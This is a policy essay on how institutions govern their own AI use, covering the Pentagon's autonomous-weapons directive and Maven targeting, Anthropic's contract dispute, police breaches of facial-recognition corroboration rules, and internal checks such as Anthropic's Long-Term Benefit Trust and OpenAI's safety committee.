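An official could cite the President's instructions either to abolish the senior review or to keep it. The White House memorandum requires the update to be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the same policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

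The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Until now, the department has only had to reissue, update or cancel its directives once a decade, which is too slow for AI. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy in this field can be out of date six months after it is adopted. But an annual review also gives the department a yearly chance to weaken the directive, and officials will face less political resistance to a routine update than to a special one.

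Gallego warned in his letter to the Pentagon that adversaries might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, so that the host country would expel American forces. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He has a point, since soldiers do not want a drone that might attack them, but that self-interest protects American troops better than it protects foreign civilians. Even Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

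The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons without waiting for the new text. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it plans to propose a commander for the new headquarters by January 7, 2027, and to have the headquarters operating by October. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

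### The Senate's proposals

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's plan to put the review into law largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's draft defence act would also require the Pentagon to keep records of how weapons select targets and to collect reports on failures and near misses in one place.

The bill by Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others:

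| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves at that stage | Three senior officials | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who approves before fielding | Three senior officials | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
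| Who can change these rules | The Pentagon | Congress |

The bill would make the review easier to pass by giving the decision to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology. The under secretary for policy would lose their current veto. The bill would also let the research and engineering under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest".

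The bill's most promising provision concerns weapons that no human continuously monitors. To exempt such a weapon, the Secretary would have to find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the congressional defence committees. The exemption would not apply if any committee objected within 30 days. Unlike the present law on waivers, this would give people outside the Pentagon a say before the weapon is in use.

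Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would also ban autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft includes rules on supervising and stopping a weapon but does not specify when a person must approve a target, so it would write much of the old ambiguity into law.

Congress had not settled the matter by October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include such limits in the final act.

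### Targeting software and the Minab strike

Militaries now often rely on AI more to identify targets than in the weapons they fire. Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence to propose targets. People then decide whether to strike them, and may use an ordinary missile.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven because Maven is not a weapon. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven and the missile as one weapon, the combination would still be exempt from the senior review because it would be semi-autonomous. That category allows software to find, identify and rank possible targets, provided that an operator selects the target.

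In the first days of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died and that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The cause is still in dispute:

- Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. NOTUS reports that the military had the school labelled as a military facility.
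- Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported.
- The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Its general position, as an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

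If the database was wrong, a human in the loop might not have helped. An officer who sees a building labelled as a military site and has no time to check the label will approve the strike the software proposes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that alone does not prove haste, because many teams work at once. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. But an officer who had only two minutes would still comply with the directive, because for software like Maven it does not require any minimum time or any check of the underlying data.

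Outdated intelligence caused mistaken strikes in earlier wars, without any AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that target planning used to involve many people with different expertise, who could catch each other's mistakes. He says AI software may consider the same factors, but people can hardly tell how it reached its answer.

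The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap. Its draft of the defence act would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

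Redefinition alone would subject Maven to the directive's rules on testing and clear displays, but not to the senior review, as long as a person still selected the targets. Coons and Reed would also require a review of AI capabilities, not only weapons. But their exceptions include systems that "are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer might use that wording to exempt Maven again.

The British Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is broader than the Pentagon's directive because it covers AI across the department, not just in weapons. The first part of the policy, which dates from November 2024, is mandatory. Each main branch of the department must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and teams must consider a system's ethical risks throughout its life.

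A British equivalent of Maven would therefore fall under JSP 936 whether or not it counted as a weapon. The American directive is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must verify, while the British policy covers more systems. Like the Pentagon, the Ministry of Defence wrote its own rules and can rewrite them.

### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A supplier can restrict a military that writes its own rules, at least while the military needs the product. Anthropic tried to do this with a contract that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

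In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum on turning the military into an "AI-first" force. In it, he told the department to put language permitting "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept such terms without two exceptions.

Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for weapons that select their own targets, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that the government, not a contractor, should decide how to use a lawful tool. They also worried that a supplier able to interpret a contract in its own favour might cut off a system during a war.

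The Pentagon is right that voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. A general should not have to ask a company's lawyers whether a missile defence counts as an autonomous weapon. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when so few laws deal with autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal ones. The main restrictions specific to them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can amend or waive. Anthropic's clause was one of the few limits the Pentagon could not change by itself.

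The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It could have got the contract terms it wanted by finding another supplier, a much milder step. PureSource News reports that the administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and that the company challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

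The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position policy for every supplier. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies.

Even this White House policy allows waivers. Agency heads may let important work continue with a disfavoured supplier for up to a year, but they must report each exception to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is less strict on duration because it sets no time limit on waivers of its senior review for autonomous weapons.

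According to PureSource News, the administration had already made an exception for the National Security Agency to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic therefore kept some leverage because its product was hard to replace, but it did not get its limits back into the Pentagon's contracts. The Senate's draft defence act does include restrictions on both of Anthropic's concerns, autonomous lethal force and domestic surveillance.

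## Written policy and daily practice: police facial recognition

The Pentagon's directive gives officials lawful ways to skip a review. Many police departments have a firmer rule about arrests based on facial recognition, but officers have broken it, usually without anyone outside the department noticing.

### From a photograph to an arrest

A typical search goes as follows:

1. A detective takes a still image of an unknown person, often from a security camera. This is the probe image.
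2. Software compares the face with a collection of photographs, such as mug shots or driver's licences.
3. The software returns a candidate list, which shows the people who look most similar.
4. A detective or a trained examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and picks one or rejects them all.
5. The detective investigates that person and makes an arrest if there is enough evidence.

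A facial recognition result is less definite than the word "match" suggests. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) explains that scientists have not agreed on what counts as a match, so software makers differ in how many candidates they show and how similar those candidates must be. Clearview AI's program searches billions of images from social media and public websites. In one Ohio assault case, its results included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. The company replied that the first two results showed the perpetrator, who later pleaded guilty.

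A candidate list can consist entirely of innocent people, so many departments, like the NYPD, have written themselves a rule that a match is only a lead. Officers need independent corroboration before an arrest, meaning evidence that connects the person to the crime and doesn't depend on their appearance, such as phone location data, fingerprints or bank records.

### How many departments broke the rule

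The broadest check on whether police follow this rule is The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Its reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. The records from 17 departments did not show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against the department's own policy. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

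These figures count a department that broke its rule once the same as one that broke it every week, so they do not show how often a match leads to an improper arrest. The 23 departments may also be unusual, since they kept detailed records and agreed to share them. But even if none of the 17 departments with unclear records broke the rule, the share that did would still be 15 of 40, or 38 percent.

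An arrest without corroboration can still catch the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made such arrests in four cases, and one suspect pleaded guilty to theft. The other three cases were still pending when the investigation came out.

In January 2025, reporters knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition search. In 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued police over the technology, listed fourteen. The known cases are few compared with the 2,500 searches Miami police alone ran in four years, but nobody knows the true number because police rarely reveal that they ran a search.

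### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury. Months later Matthew Shute, a detective who had run out of other leads, searched a regional collection of more than 250,000 mug shots. The search led to the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four, according to The Washington Post.

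| Step | What happened | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Shute used a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask | The software's manual says the image "needs to be high quality" |
| Candidate list | The software returned several people, and Shute pursued Gatlin, who had no apparent ties to the crime scene | The city's policy says a result "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision" |
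| Photo lineup | The victim first discarded Gatlin's photo, then chose it after prompting from a detective | Accepted practice calls for an impartial administrator and no prompting |
| Charge | The complaint said only that Gatlin "has been identified" | A supervisor or prosecutor could have asked how |

The victim told the officers that he remembered very little. He pointed to another man's photo before a detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. His choice of Gatlin was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint.

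Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched a video of the lineup and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not consider these steps a reliable way to identify a suspect.

The best time to stop the case was after the candidate list and before the lineup, when the detectives' only evidence was a resemblance. The policy forbade using the match as the "sole basis" for a decision, but once a witness had chosen Gatlin's photo, the detectives had a second piece of evidence and could continue under that wording.

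The trouble is that a lineup is not independent of the search that came before it. The software picks people who look like the culprit, so a witness may well choose one of them even if they are innocent. Suppose a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit 80 percent of the time. The value of the identification then depends on how often the witness would pick an innocent person in the candidate's place:

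| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the candidate is innocent | Chance that the candidate is guilty after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a suspect whom police found without using his looks | 10% | 67% |
| Witness picks a suspect whom the software chose as a look-alike | 60% | 25% |
| Phone records place the suspect at the scene (90% likely if he is guilty) | 1% | 96% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a match plus a lineup can leave police only slightly better informed than the match alone. In the second row, the identification raises the chance of guilt by 5 percentage points. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind. Under a settlement with a man they had wrongly arrested, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification.

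Corroboration also catches mistakes unrelated to the software. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and he spent three days in jail. The software had correctly identified him in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque there the same day. According to his lawyer, police never checked his bank accounts or the time of the transaction, either of which would have exposed the error.

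### Why officers stop following the rule

Officers often accept the software's answer without checking it properly, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print appeared at the top of the computer's list. A detective reviewing a ranked list of faces may make the same mistake.

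Training doesn't always prevent mistaken matches. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates as the man who had stolen watches from a shop. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", among other features. Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams, partly because of her choice.

Some officers have overlooked obvious physical differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the images was not pregnant. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The NYPD's policy includes explicit penalties for misuse, but it did not prevent that arrest.

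*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that in cases like these the police failed, not the software. It suggests that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look alike. This is a fair description of most of the known cases, though nobody has independently tested the programs on the poor images that police often use. But better software will make the corroboration rule more important, because officers will have more reason to trust it and the innocent people it does return will look even more like the culprit.

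Supervisors could catch an officer who skips corroboration, but only if they can tell that it is missing. St. Louis County's police say they require a supervisor to review any case in which facial recognition helps lead to an arrest. A supervisor who reads only that a suspect "has been identified" would have to ask how. In the 17 departments whose records did not show whether officers had corroborated a match, a supervisor working from the same records could not have checked whether officers followed the rule either.

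Some officials also think it is enough for an officer to compare the faces by eye. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor in Florence, Kentucky, defended the police there by saying that officers must be able "to use common sense and available methods". But an officer who compares two faces after the software has paired them is repeating the software's comparison and is influenced by its result.

The Florence police jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective who identified him to proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. The judge saw "good reason" to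 think that a court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he made the identification. The detective denies wrongdoing.

### Defendants who never learn of the search

A defendant's lawyer has the strongest reason to ask whether police corroborated a match, but most defendants' lawyers do not get the chance. Gatlin's lawyer had never heard of police using facial recognition until she saw it mentioned in his police report. She then exposed the flaws in the case against him.

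Miami's police have kept unusually detailed records since 2020. Over four years they ran 2,500 facial recognition searches, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, or about 12, learned that police had used the technology, according to The Washington Post. The number may be somewhat higher, because the reporters could not reach everyone. The department also said that officers sometimes ran a search only to find a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how often.

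In January 2024 an assistant chief of the Miami police told Congress that his department was the first to be "completely transparent about" its use of facial recognition. But the county's top prosecutor said the police had not told even her office about it in the vast majority of cases. After seeing the reporters' findings, both the police and the prosecutors planned clearer disclosure rules. The prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 past cases.

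Other departments hide the searches deliberately. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result comes with the instruction "Please do not document this investigative lead." The department says it would disclose the source if someone asked in a criminal case, but a defendant who has never heard of the search has no reason to ask. A Louisiana detective who wanted to arrest Quran Reid swore that a "credible source" had identified Reid, but the source was facial recognition software. Reid, who lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail.

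Police in Pflugerville, Texas, defend not disclosing facial recognition searches by saying that their reports don't list every tool and database a detective uses. That would be reasonable if the search only suggested where to look and other evidence then proved the case, but not when the rest of the evidence is a lineup, because defence lawyers can't show that the search influenced the witness's choice unless they know about it. Leaving out the searches also makes violations harder to detect, which, by the earlier comparison, makes breaking a rule easier than amending or waiving it.

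### Getting the result from someone else

If a rule covers only a department's own searches, officers can avoid it by getting results from another agency. Austin and San Francisco both banned their police from using facial recognition, and officers in both cities secretly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. Austin has since rewritten its policy to prohibit this.

Police can also receive a match they did not request. A bank investigator looking into fraud in Maryland emailed a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler report that the bank investigator told police in Montgomery County about the software but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized"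 her. Detectives who did not know the name came from a face search could hardly apply a rule about face searches. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021.

Three years later, Montgomery police captain Nicholas Picerno said "we're not making arrests based solely on facial recognition leads", according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. That may have been true in 2024, but the detectives who sought Williams's arrest could have said the same, because they had also compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike.

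Anderson reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) that some local police already have access to a facial recognition app that immigration agents use, and that Homeland Security has drawn up plans to issue the technology to local police. Officers with the app can run searches outside their department's procedures unless its policy covers tools from other agencies.

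### New Orleans

The New Orleans city council wrote the main limits on the police department's use of facial recognition in a 2022 ordinance, so by the test applied earlier to city councils and their police, the department was not governing itself. The department still broke those limits, or came very close to doing so.

The ordinance allowed searches only for violent crimes and missing people, and never as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public. A detective first had to exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect and get a supervisor's approval. The department then sent a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council.

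A federal audit found that officers made 19 requests through the official route in 2023 and that only one produced a useful match. ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because of the delays and poor results. The low match rate may have meant that the examiners were rightly cautious, but detectives with open cases mostly saw it as an inconvenience.

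Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, offered police a much quicker system. The group has access to about 5,000 cameras in the city, and more than 200 of them can recognise faces. From early 2023 the system compared passers-by with a watch list and sent the name and location of a possible match straight to officers' phones. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), the cameras played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The department mentioned none of these arrests in its mandatory reports to the council.

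Those reports listed one arrest from the official process since October 2022. Project NOLA claims its cameras have led to at least 34 arrests since early 2023, though nobody outside the group can verify that figure. Still, an officer looking for a suspect had an obvious reason to prefer the phone alerts.

The department says it "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" its members' use of Project NOLA's AI. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared an alert to a call from a resident who has seen a crime from her window. In *Face value* (Schirm, 2025), Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog, said the ordinance let police use results they had neither requested nor controlled, so "technically, no law was broken".

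This argument works for a genuine tip, but it is less convincing for the alerts. Lagarde said that individual officers downloaded the app and signed up (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*, 2025), which means they asked for the alerts. In one case a detective also sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde identified him by facial recognition, put him on the watch list and alerted police when he walked past a camera. The department says the detective had asked only for video. The ordinance left police some room to request evidence about a specific crime from others, so the detective's request may have been lawful. A permanent watch on city streets is much harder to reconcile with a ban on using the technology for surveillance.

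The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain raised them as a possible problem. She deserves some credit for acting before the story was published, though reporters had begun requesting records in February. She promised to obey the ordinance and, if the department was violating it, to "stop it, correct it". She supports live facial recognition and wants the city to run its own system under clear limits.

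After the pause began, Project NOLA's staff kept passing suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email. In December 2025, Lagarde called these tips "unsolicited" in NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). But *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that he could find suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account".

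Matthew Wollenweber, the researcher who obtained the emails, filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it on the grounds that their requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. The ordinance limits little if asking someone else to search does not count as use. Wollenweber also says that the department never ordered its officers to stop. The ACLU, which opposes live facial recognition in general, claims that the practice continued into 2026, but this is an inference, since Wollenweber received no records from after November. The emails are strong evidence that the pause was incomplete.

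The department also tried to change the rule. A police legal official wrote a draft ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. It would have required a supervisor's approval for every use and a contract with any outside provider. The council repeatedly delayed its vote, and by December 2025 the proposal had stalled.

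The council could therefore stop the police from amending the rule, whereas no outsider could stop Anthropic from amending its policy. But the council relied on the department to report its own searches, and the department left out the ones that mattered, so having an outsider write the rule did not make a breach easier to notice.

### Where police followed the rules

Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave reporters documents showing that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since a 2022 state law required them to. This is the clearest measured case of compliance, although the state legislature wrote the rule, which covered disclosure, not corroboration. It shows that an ordinary police department can manage the paperwork.

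Of the 23 departments with usable records, eight were not found to have made uncorroborated arrests. Their records may not cover every case, but they suggest that officers can use the software and still look for other evidence. Federal investigators did so on a large scale after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, using facial recognition along with phone location data and social media posts. The investigation has produced more than 1,200 convictions. Those cases had national attention and many investigators, which a routine case such as a stolen phone does not.

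London's police use live facial recognition openly, from vans parked near busy places, and the city says the programme has not led to a single false arrest since it began in 2016. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that people wrongly flagged by the cameras must prove their innocence to the officers who stop them. A count of false arrests leaves out those stops and cannot show whether officers followed their policy before each arrest.

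## Dividing the roles inside one institution

The New Orleans police reported on their own use of facial recognition and left out the live alerts. An institution can reduce this kind of problem by dividing tasks among different people. It can also create an internal check, a person or office assigned to test, object to or block a use of AI. How well the check works depends largely on how much control the rest of the institution has over that person or office.

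### Five roles

A self-written AI rule involves five roles: writing the rule, using the system, granting exceptions, checking compliance and punishing breaches. Giving one person any two of these roles creates a problem, as these invented examples show.

| Roles held by one person | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and using | The rule permits whatever the user already does | A detective who likes searching blurry photos writes a policy with no standard for image quality |
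| Writing and granting exceptions | A strict public rule hides a looser practice | An official publishes a demanding weapons test, then excuses most weapons from it |
| Writing and checking | The author overlooks flaws in the rule | An engineer who designed a safety test reports that a model passed, though the test misses the main danger |
| Writing and punishing | The author decides afterwards what the rule meant | A chief judge reads a new ban into vague AI guidance and disciplines a clerk for breaking it |
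| Using and granting exceptions | The user is excused whenever the rule is inconvenient | A commander who is late for an operation waives the testing of his own drones |
| Using and checking | The user's mistakes go unnoticed | A detective confirms a face match by looking at the two faces again |
| Using and punishing | Nobody pays for a breach that the boss wanted | A police chief who encouraged an unapproved app decides whether to discipline the officers who used it |
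| Granting exceptions and checking | A bad exception never counts as a breach | A compliance officer audits searches that she approved and records them all as authorised |
| Granting exceptions and punishing | Favourites get permission after the event | A manager backdates an approval for one engineer and suspends another for the same shortcut |
| Checking and punishing | People hide problems from the checker | Engineers stop mentioning near misses to a reviewer who can fire them |

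Few institutions can give every rule five separate officials. If a small police department can manage only two separations, it should stop detectives from checking their own searches and from granting their own exceptions. Whoever uses the system bears the burden of complying, and so has the strongest reason to be lenient. Letting one official both check and punish is less harmful, and it makes the checker harder to ignore.

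Dividing approval among several officials adds little protection if they all defer to the same boss. Suppose five officials must all approve an AI system, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw and objecting. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If the other four copy the first, the chance is still 20 percent.

### Internal separation of powers

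In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers*, the law professor Katyal (2006) applied this idea to the US government. He argued that Congress had often failed to restrain the President after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the executive branch needed checks within itself. He called this solution second-best to a legislature that does its job.

Katyal proposed giving agencies overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, would have to convince each other. He also wanted civil servants to have secure careers, so that they could object without fear of retaliation. His model was the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets employees anywhere in the world send an objection to the department's leaders. He says those who use it are often promoted.

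Katyal's main example of a badly designed check was the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the President on the law and also settles legal disputes between agencies. An adviser who rules against the President may soon lose the job, and the head of the office and all its deputies are political appointees. Katyal listed several of the office's opinions on the treatment of terrorism suspects that the Supreme Court later rejected. He was not neutral, having been lead counsel in one of those cases, but his evidence was the Court's own rulings. He wanted a separate official to settle the disputes between agencies.

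The main objection is that whoever appoints and funds a checker can leave it powerless. A president can choose a loyal official, dismiss a difficult one or cut the office's staff. Even under Katyal's plan, the President could override the new official's decisions. The best reply is that somebody must at least decide to override the official and may have to defend that decision. Katyal also wanted agencies to report to Congress, which would make such decisions harder to hide.

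Appointees sometimes resist the person who appointed them. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts how, in 1971, President Nixon's White House counsel looked for ways to use the federal government against the President's political enemies. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service refused to use a list of those enemies to choose whom to audit. Nixon could have replaced them, but he could not conduct the audits himself.

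In *Internal separation of powers*, the longer version of his essay, Katyal also discusses Elena Kagan's case for strong presidential control of agencies. Her view has democratic appeal because voters elect the President, not the civil servants who might obstruct him. This is a serious reason to limit internal checks in the Pentagon, but a much weaker one in an AI company, because voters don't elect its chief executive.

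### Who appoints, removes, sees and blocks

A checker's strength is easier to judge from who appoints it, who can remove it, what it can see and what it can block than from its title. The table gives these details for five checks, using version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and the later additions to the Trust's powers.

| Check | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | What it can see | What it can block |
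|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy does not say | The policy does not say | Full risk assessments and staff reports of breaches | Development and release decisions, which the officer must approve |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | The rules are unpublished; terms last one year | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Some Risk Reports; it can also replace most directors |
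| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Safety processes for building and releasing models | Any release |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, who must tell Congress why | Test plans, records and results | Inadequate plans for testing major weapons, but not the weapons themselves |
| West Midlands Police's ethics committee | The police and their elected commissioner | The same two | Projects that the police submit | Nothing; it gives advice |

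### Anthropic's officer and Trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer holds several roles that should be kept separate, according to the first table. According to Anthropic, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports that someone has broken it. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, staff can send it to a board member instead.

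The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder can more easily refuse a chief executive than an ordinary employee can, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

The chief executive and the officer together have the final say on whether a Risk Report is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

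The one exception is when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger its competitors have already created. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. This trigger is well chosen, because any company in a race can make that argument. But the staff who write the report have some influence over which argument it relies on.

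Anthropic created the Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company a say in running it. The board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and Anthropic said that trustees would elect their own successors, which they do in consultation with the company.

The Trust's main power is to choose directors, and Anthropic phased it in. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later grew to seven members. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, its appointees became a majority of the board.

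The Trust could lose that majority without any change to the rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty by early October. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the company's rules let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust therefore had no majority while the seat was empty.

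Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the structure described in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders share control of 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep this power until their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

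The Trust can therefore change who runs the company, but it has little direct control over what they do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under the prospectus the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under rules the company has not disclosed. Both descriptions could be right if those decisions are rare events, such as a sale of the company.

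Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday that they consider dangerous. Unless the Risk Report needs their approval, their options are to complain to the board or to replace directors with people who might overrule the chief executive. Finding and briefing new directors in four days would be difficult. The threat of removal is more useful over months, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to take the trustees seriously.

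The trustees also need to be able to recognize when something is wrong. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving the Trust regular briefings and the right to request outside reviews, though the company's own staff provide the briefings.

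Stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic calls the provision a failsafe. One reason to have it is the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the subject of research described in Fortune (2026), which is that guardians of a mission may end up defeating it. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. But the people who can correct a mistaken Trust include those it is supposed to restrain, and because the trust agreement is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how easily the Trust could be overruled.

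### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. When the company reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a promise that the committee could require changes "up to and including halting the release of models" (Delaware News, 2025). The committee can do this even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone has broken a rule. This helps when the rule is badly written or out of date.

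The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. The same agreements require those directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this requirement the most important concession the attorneys general won.

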